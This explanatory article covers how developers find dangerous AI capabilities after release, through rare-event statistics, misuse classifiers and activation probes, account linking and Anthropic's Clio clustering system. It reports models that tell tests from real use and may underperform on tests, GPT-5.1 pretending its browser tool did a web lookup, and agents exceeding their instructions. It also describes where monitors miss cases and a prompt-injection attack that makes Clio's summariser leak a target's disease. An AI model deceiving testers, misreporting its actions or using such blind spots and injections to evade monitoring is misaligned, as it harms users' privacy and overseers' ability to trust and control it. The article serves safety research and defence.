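# How dangerous AI capabilities are discovered after release: usage monitoring, threat intelligence and incident reports

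## Why some capabilities are first seen after release

Companies that develop large AI models test each new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. These are things a model can do that would let a person, or the model itself, cause serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or the production of a toxin. The results inform the decision to release the model and the choice of safeguards, but they are incomplete. Attackers have used released models to run intrusions, security researchers have used them to find zero-days (software vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed), and ordinary users have accidentally discovered abilities that the developer did not test.

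The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare, says that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The report warns that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment".

### Capability, use and uplift

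On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. What people can do with it depends on what surrounds it. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In a typical loop, the scaffold sends the model a task, runs whatever command the model writes, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes this code as a layer that structures inputs and outputs and mediates between the model, the user and the tools. An agent is a model in a scaffold that carries out many steps with little human direction.

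Elicitation covers the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. When a model fails a task in an evaluation, the result therefore reflects both the model and the elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, argues that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine, a textbook or an older model. AI safety researchers mostly use the word for a gain that creates or amplifies a risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain in output. The word also implies that there is a gain, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the evidence does not always support this.

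Reports of misuse often conflate three findings: that a model can do something, that someone is using it to do so, and that the model made a difference (uplift). If an account asks a model for malicious code and gets it, the log proves use, but it proves capability only if somebody runs the code and it works. The log is very little evidence of uplift, because the same person might have copied equivalent code from a public site in an hour. A model can also have a capability for months before anyone with bad intentions tries it.

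A model can be good at a task without improving the work of the people who use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial with the same cases and scoring, the clinician and the model each made an independent assessment, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The first trial had therefore missed uplift that was available through a different way of working. A trial that finds no uplift for would-be attackers has the same weakness,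 because it tests one way of working with the model and attackers may find a better one.

A capability finding does not measure risk by itself. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability assessments cover what a model can do, and that evaluators have little guidance on how to use those results to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm.

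### Four ways a test can miss a capability

A pre-release test can miss a capability because of limits in its tasks, elicitation effort, scaffold or number of trials.

The simplest reason a capability is first seen after release is that nobody tested for it. Evaluations for harmful capabilities check for knowledge and skills that someone thought of in advance, and Bengio and colleagues note that such tests miss risks from use in new domains and on novel tasks. Red teams, groups who play the part of an attacker, help because they can pursue leads as they find them. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little access or few resources.

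OpenAI has documented that GPT-5.1 sometimes did sums in its browser tool and then carried on as though it had looked something up on the web. This "calculator hacking" is mild misbehaviour rather than a dangerous capability, but it shows that developers cannot measure a category of behaviour they have not yet thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking real conversations with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message, letting the unreleased model write the next reply, and having an automated auditor search the replies for anything odd. Such an audit would have caught calculator hacking before release.

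Testing a new model on old conversations has limits, which the researchers report themselves. Most of their forecasts of how often a known misbehaviour would occur were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but for calculator hacking in the later GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute that error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model, so if a new model comes with a new kind of tool, earlier prompts may never trigger the risks it brings.

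Evaluators complain more often about weak elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a test may allow less computing power per answer, fewer attempts, or worse tools and scaffolds than users will have later. *Frontier Lag* cites a finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation. How much effort is enough depends on whom the developer is worried about. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot seriously help a cyberattacker, accepts limited elicitation if the attackers are unsophisticated but calls for repeated rounds of work on prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds if they are sophisticated. Even after that work, it is particularly hard to establish that a model lacks a capability, according to *International AI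 Safety Report* (2025), because what a model does depends on the skill of the person prompting it.

A model's behaviour during testing can also make its capabilities harder to elicit. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a detector built on GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. For every conventional type of test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. A model that can tell the difference could perform worse on tests, though the detection rate alone does not show that it does.

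Some capabilities are first seen after release because scaffolds have improved since testing, even though the original elicitation was as good as anyone could make it at the time. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives the early example of AutoGPT, a framework that let users chain calls to GPT-4 and connect it to tools. A technically skilled user who builds such an agent may get more out of the model than by chatting with it, which is why *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that evaluators test agents separately from people using a chat window.

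*DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows how much the scaffold matters. Every fine-tuned model in the study lost performance on at least one scaffold other than the one it was trained with. The study raises the concern that published scores are too high, because developers tend to report results from the scaffold that suits their model, so it is not direct evidence that safety test scores are too low. But it does show that a score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and after release the developer no longer chooses the scaffold.

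That leaves events too rare for the number of trials, where the size of the problem can be calculated.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same request can meet with a refusal thousands of times and then, once, with an answer. Let p be the chance that a behaviour appears on any one query. If the queries are independent, the chance that it never appears in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that it appears at least once is

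1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a behaviour with p of one in a million, this gives:

| Queries | Chance of at least one occurrence | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

A behaviour can be rare enough that a developer who runs 10,000 test queries will almost certainly miss it, yet common enough that it will almost certainly appear once the public has made ten million. Large services handle billions of queries a day.

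The formula also applies to hard tasks at which a model occasionally succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, a test with ten attempts has a 0.5% chance of producing a success. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 92% chance, and if he can easily check which attempt worked, the failures use up only computing time.

A behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear many times after release. If it has not appeared in n trials, the highest rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 10,000 trials without a single event still allow a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would produce 3,000 events in ten million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without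 an event. Simulation from old conversations has the same limitation. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

All of this assumes that the queries are independent and that test queries and real ones come from the same mix. Ordinary use gradually drifts from the test mix as people find new things to do with a model. Attackers break the assumptions from the start because they are trying to raise p. They choose queries they expect to work, change the wording after each refusal, and reuse whatever succeeded.

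Simply rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model produce 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model under test. The chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was roughly one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Someone would need about 745,000 attempts with the original wording to have an even chance of a harmful answer, but only four with the worst rewording. A bound from the rule of three applies only to the queries in the test, so it doesn't limit the risk from other phrasings.

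### Forecasting failures from small tests

Nobody can run billions of test queries, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict failures at large scale from a test too small to contain any. This requires a finer measurement than pass or fail, so the paper uses elicitation probability. If a model answers the same question many times and gives the harmful answer in 2 of 1,000 replies, the question has an elicitation probability of 0.2%. When a model refuses two questions on a single try, their elicitation probabilities can still differ a thousandfold. Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities.

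The forecast extends the top end of that ranking. A test of 1,000 questions gives a rough idea of the elicitation probability that one question in 1,000 exceeds, and the developer wants to know the level that one in 100,000 exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a straight line at the high end of these scores:

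log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, and a is negative. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test, set S(ψ) to 1/n, and solve for ψ, the score that the worst of n questions should reach.

The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the top question. In an invented example, the top question in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the top question in 1,000 has one in 10,000, so −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another tenfold increase brings it to 6.1, a probability of about 0.2%, and one more brings it to 4.1, or about 1.7%. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 questions, none of which worked more than once in 10,000 tries, would therefore give a top question in 100,000 that yields the harmful answer about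 once in 60 tries.

The researchers tested the method with model-generated queries asking for instructions on ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, mostly using Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They used results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

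Those numbers are useful for planning, but rough. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the tenfold band were far off. Most of that error came from very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was under 0.02. In a safety test, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

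Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a telling keyword in it, because counting every possible harmful answer takes a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at larger scales but could not verify it. A more serious limitation for dangerous capabilities is that they assume deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that adversaries do not adapt. People change what they ask once a model is out and they have learned what it can do, but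 Jones and colleagues leave this distribution shift for later work. The method therefore handles growth in the number of attempts much better than growth in the skill of the people making them.

Angell and colleagues show that one reply per question is a poor guide to whether a model will give harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used no jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training). When they looked only at the single most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

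Sampling on that scale for every question is impractical, so they use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They build an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activations towards harmful answers, then sample from that version because it produces harmful outputs more often. Each harmful output x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless outputs counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful outputs. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

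The researchers also used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the approximate worst-case risk on the other 70%. Both sets came from the same rewording procedure, so the test does not show how well the forecasts would hold against attackers who adapt. The technique also needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders lack for the leading commercial systems. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, and risk is harder to estimate for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

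Other work studies still rarer events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical, and proposes a better way to score the estimates.

These techniques all start from a definition of the output to look for, which can be a sentence, a keyword or the judgment of a second model. They make rare outputs easier to study, but they can't detect a capability that nobody thought to define or that depends on a scaffold nobody has written yet. The first evidence of such a capability has to come from use.

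### Where the evidence turns up

Evidence from use after release is found in several places, including the developer's logs of prompts and outputs, except for customers whose contracts rule out keeping them. Automated tools analyze these logs in bulk. Misuse classifiers score conversations or accounts for signs of prohibited use, and systems such as Anthropic's Clio group conversations by topic. The logs are good evidence of how a model is used and fair evidence of what it can do, but they mostly don't show what happened after a conversation ended.

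Investigators at the developer start with a flagged account or a tip and try to work out who was behind the activity, what they wanted and how much of the work the model did. Users try things out of curiosity or need, with no particular harm in mind, and often publish what they find. Victims of an attack and the outside analysts who examine the damage can see effects that never appear in a developer's logs, but they may be unable to tell whether a model was involved, or which one.

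Reports required by law are the newest of these channels. Much of what Ziosi and colleagues call impact and incident data still reaches the public through collections such as the AI Incident Database, which developers don't have to contribute to. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of developers' voluntary risk management into legal requirements. When companies must report serious incidents, authorities can learn of cases that the companies would otherwise have kept to themselves.

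## How developers monitor use

A user who asks a commercial model to find the weak points in an online shop's login page may own the shop, test its security for a living, or plan to rob it, and it is often unclear from the text which. The model can answer or refuse. The developer also runs separate software that scores the exchange as it happens, adds the result to what the developer knows about the account, and stores the text for later analysis, and in a few cases a person reads it.

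OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), lists the layers of its own system as refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, offline detection and threat disruption. Developers differ in the details, but a simplified system looks like this:

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's internal activations during the exchange | A score, with suspicious exchanges going to a larger classifier |
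| Misuse classifier | The text of the request and of the answer so far | A decision to block or continue, and a flag on the account |
| Account signals | Flags, payment details, login locations, links to other accounts | A ranking of accounts for review |
| Offline review | Stored conversations, including those without a flag | Groups of conversations or accounts that need a closer look |
| Human investigators | Suspicious accounts and their history | Bans, warnings to other organisations, new examples for the classifiers |

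### Scoring a conversation as it happens

When a misuse classifier's score for a conversation passes a threshold, the developer's software can stop the answer, trigger a second check or flag the account. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

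Anthropic's previous system checked the request and the answer separately. The newer "exchange classifier" scores them together, which helps because some answers look harmless without the question. It scores a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it can stop an answer partway through. Testers trying to break the two systems found 13 serious weaknesses in the old one over 695,000 queries and two in the new one over 226,000. The new system's rate per query is about half the old one's, but it is based on only two weaknesses.

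The exchange classifier is itself a language model, and running it on all traffic took about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a model that needs less computation in front of it, which passed on about a tenth of the traffic. This first model can be set to flag traffic on weak evidence, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

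They then replaced the cheap model with a probe. When a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. The model already computes x to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers average the scores over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one odd word could trigger an alarm for a whole conversation.

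In the final design, a probe screens all traffic. Anything it flags is then judged by a probe and a separate classifier in combination. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first published version, and used about a fortieth of the computing the exchange classifier needed. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

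Other systems now combine the same parts. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on activations to its defences against cyber abuse. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security software, says Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5 also pass traffic from a probe to a language-model classifier.

A flag rate doesn't show how much misuse a system misses. For that, the developer needs conversations with known labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for cyberattack requests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for the probe they selected, alongside those for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when they prompted it to act as the classifier:

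| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses on attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe performs well for something that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A basic probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a few suspicious lines barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

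Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and Gemini decides the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

### Why most alarms are false

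Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. This weighting accepts more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms, which is reasonable because attacks are rare.

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are serious misuse. Its classifier catches 99% of misuse (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). On an average day, it catches 9.9 of the 10 real cases. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless conversations, so only about one in a thousand flagged conversations is serious misuse.

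If π is the share of conversations that are misuse, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

With π at one in a million, f matters far more than s. Raising sensitivity to 100% would let the developer catch one more real case every ten days, while cutting f tenfold would remove 9,000 false alarms a day.

The developer could add a second check that catches 95% of the real cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, 100 false alarms would remain. The last column of the table shows how many people the developer would need to read every remaining alarm, if each alarm takes ten minutes and each person works eight hours a day.

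| Invented system | Real cases flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 209 |
| With an independent second check | 9.4 | 100 | 8.6% | 3 |
| With a second check that repeats a fifth of the classifier's false alarms | 9.4 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 42 |

The second check wrongly discards an average of one real case every two days, but it reduces an unmanageable workload to one a small team can handle. Most of this benefit disappears when the two checks tend to be wrong about the same conversations, as in the bottom row.

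Real systems probably fall between those two rows. In Google's tests, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both raised far more false alarms on legitimate security questions than on ordinary coding. So when the probe sends on a harmless conversation, the language model is more likely than average to get it wrong too. But Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up partly different signals, and that combining them worked better than either alone.

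Applied to the hypothetical service, Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% would still produce 5,000 flags a day, and the older rate of 0.38% would produce 38,000. These volumes are workable if a flag only stops an answer. Stopping an answer by mistake annoys a user, but a mistaken investigation takes up staff time and exposes private conversations, and a mistaken ban may cut a business off from a tool it depends on. A developer can therefore block answers automatically on evidence that would be much too weak for a ban.

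### Linking conversations, accounts and agents

Developers can also raise the share of alarms that are real by judging whole accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose a million harmless accounts each hold 50 conversations, and the false-positive rate is again 0.1%. Nearly 49,000 of those accounts will have at least one flag, but only about 19 will have three or more. If the sensitivity is 99%, an account with three misuse conversations has a 97% chance of being flagged for all three.

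That calculation assumes that false flags are independent of each other, which makes the system look better than it is. Someone who teaches computer security will set off the same classifier week after week. A developer can infer from repeated flags that an account has an unusual interest, but needs other information to work out why.

Some of that information comes from outside the conversations. Accounts that share a payment card may belong to one person, and a login from a new country may mean someone has taken over an account. Neither signal proves much by itself, because families share cards and people travel. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated tools that analyse both content and behaviour, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When OpenAI bans a user, it may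 also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an Anthropic risk score for accounts that draws on activity in the Claude.ai chat service, the coding agent Claude Code and the programming interface (API) through which customers connect their own software. The score combines the output of safety classifiers with threat intelligence from public and internal sources.

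This kind of linking matters more with agents. In a chat, the harmful request and the harmful answer usually sit next to each other. An agent may take hundreds of steps, such as listing files, testing a password or reading an error message. These steps are also routine for system administrators, so the monitor has to assess the whole sequence, including what the agent did with the result of each step.

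Guru and colleagues found that counting suspicious techniques was not enough to identify the riskiest accounts. The highest-risk operation among the 832 banned accounts they studied had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because the attackers had built a scaffold in which the model linked the steps together and carried them out. As of June 2026, Anthropic was developing signals to detect long runs of autonomous action, changes of direction that the model chose during an attack, and operations that used outside tools.

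Developers also have to monitor their own agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which followed incidents in test environments run by outside partners, describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Monitoring in that setting is meant to detect when the agent itself goes beyond its instructions, since there may be no malicious customer to find.

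People carry out the last stage of monitoring. OpenAI's trained reviewers assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, with limited access to user data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat intelligence team investigates suspicious activity and uses what it learns to strengthen the company's safeguards. This can allow classifiers to automatically detect methods of misuse that investigators first found by hand.

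### Why classifiers miss the unexpected

Developers train classifiers on kinds of harm that people have already identified. Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google trained its probe largely on attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had chosen and labelled. Both can generalise to new wordings of a familiar request, but there is no reason to expect either to give a high score to a kind of harm that was absent from its training.

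However accurate it is, a classifier also can't detect misuse in traffic that doesn't pass through it. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a risk report.

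A developer can find uses that nobody predicted by looking for what conversations have in common. Anthropic built Clio to do this (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). It shows analysts titles and summaries of groups of similar conversations, which they can browse without first deciding what to search for.

Clio begins by extracting facets, or attributes, from each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the topic or the user's request, a small language model writes a short summary, following instructions to leave out private information. The conversation about the shop's login page might be summarized as "find security weaknesses in a web login page".

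A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can run into the thousands. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. In doing so it reduces

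J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and m(i) is the centre of its cluster. Since the algorithm works on meaning, it can bring together requests that share no keywords.

A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description for it. Clio then sorts the clusters into a hierarchy. The login-page conversation might sit in a cluster about testing websites for flaws, inside a broader group on computer security, inside a top-level category for software. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or a map, and colour the clusters by language, growth or the share of conversations that the safety classifiers flagged.

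For ordinary research, Clio also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. That model grades text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (entirely general). In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no cluster description scored 3 or below.

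Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the first summaries. At that price, the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day could cover all of them for about $4,900 a day. But the estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, and a long session with an agent can be many times that length.

### How well Clio works

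To test Clio from end to end, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial transcripts in 15 languages across 20 known categories, such as financial planning. Clio clustered the transcripts without access to the categories, then matched each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the transcripts in the correct category, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 transcripts about the kinds of subjects that matter most for safety, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers suspect that Claude's reluctance to deal with these subjects damaged both the test data and the summaries, and some of the categories overlapped. The categories in both sets were also large, averaging roughly 1,000 transcripts each, so the results provide little evidence about whether Clio would find a topic that came up only three times.

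People also checked the individual steps, and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main weakness was in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out requests but tended to keep the most harmful one.

Anthropic has used Clio for safety in three ways, with the clearest success in finding coordinated abuse. Clio produced a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier judging them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Investigators looked at the accounts and found a spam network, which Anthropic removed. Clio also exposed a group of accounts using an identical, complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

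Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. The safety team used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, Clio found clusters of conversations that Anthropic checked further, and it removed accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid.

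The last use is to check the safety classifiers. Claude scored how worrying each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations was, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, harmless programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the comparison uses Claude's scores as the standard, it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

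These results are good evidence that Clio can detect patterns, but weaker evidence that it can discover dangerous capabilities. The abuse that Tamkin and colleagues describe consists of spam, explicit content, resale and campaigning, all of which people already knew a language model could help with. Clio might show that users had begun to give a model a new and dangerous kind of task, but it works only from logged conversations, so it can't confirm that the model's help worked.

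### The lone dangerous user

The rule that discards small clusters protects privacy, but it also means that if only one person asks about an unusual weapon, the cluster is removed before an analyst sees it. The published results also exclude business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through the API.

Anthropic applies different rules when it uses Clio for safety. These runs keep small clusters and skip the final privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. The runs also include some of the traffic sent directly to Anthropic's API. They exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

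Even with the small clusters restored, Clio is poor at finding one extreme case. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a conversation unlike all the others will usually end up in the nearest large one, under a title that describes the other conversations there. The researchers say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. To find a lone attacker, the developer depends on a classifier that covers the subject, a signal from the account or a tip from outside.

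### An attack on Clio's privacy protections

Developers' broad searches of private conversations are easier to justify if the results protect the privacy of the people in them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether Clio's results do so by running their own copy of the system. Their attacker is an outsider who can open accounts, submit conversations and read the published cluster descriptions.

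The attack uses prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model will later process. The attacker submits conversations similar to the target's so that Clio groups them together. Instructions in the submitted conversations then lead the summarising model to include the target's private details in the cluster's description. These conversations also bring the cluster up to the minimum size, which defeats the rule meant to keep individuals hidden.

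The researchers made up 100 medical conversations and mixed them with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's disease. One version of the attack makes no guess unless it finds an answer. It extracted the disease from 65% of the conversations when Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, and 98.4% of its answers were right. When Clio ran on Anthropic's Claude models, for which the company had designed Clio's prompts, the attack extracted the disease from 17% of the conversations, and all its answers were right.

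Analysing more conversations together gives some protection. In a further test with Claude models, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of conversations from which the attacker could extract the disease fell from 26% with 1,000 background conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's published analysis of general use covered a million conversations. However, a low average rate does not help the few people whose details do leak, and an attacker who gets an answer can be confident in it.

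The researchers gave Clio's privacy auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had correctly extracted a disease. It marked none of them as a violation and gave more than half the top score of 5. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or addresses and that age and gender are common facts. This is true of each detail separately but overlooks what the details reveal together.

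When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how practical the attack would be but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to studies by outside researchers, and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers' audit did not cover an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who plants conversations before a study begins. Both findings can be right, since the testers and Annamalai's team assumed attackers with different powers.

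This dispute concerns the descriptions that Anthropic shares or publishes. In the safety runs, authorised staff can already see which accounts are involved.

A stronger defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a system's output so that one person's record can have only a limited effect on it. Formally, if two sets of conversations D and D′ differ in a single record, then for any set of possible outputs S,

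P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give better protection. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania, a system similar to Clio that offers this guarantee. With ε at 25, the attack's share of correct answers fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. That is a large improvement for a setting where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless (e²⁵ is about 72 billion). With ε at 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

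The noise makes the results less useful, and Urania covers fewer topics than Clio even at weak privacy settings. It also protects each conversation separately, so a person who has many conversations gets less protection than the formula suggests. Limiting the influence of any one conversation can work for published usage statistics, but it is badly suited to safety work, where investigators may need to find a single conversation.

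## How an investigation turns flagged accounts into evidence of capability

Most of the evidence about a flagged account comes from an investigator reading its history. Developers publish some of these investigations as threat reports, which supply much of the evidence in the public debate about what attackers gain from AI.

### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who pass on intelligence, and public sources. Investigators review the activity to understand what the user was doing and how, and they identify the user where the evidence allows. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. It sometimes shares the findings with governments,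 partners and the public.

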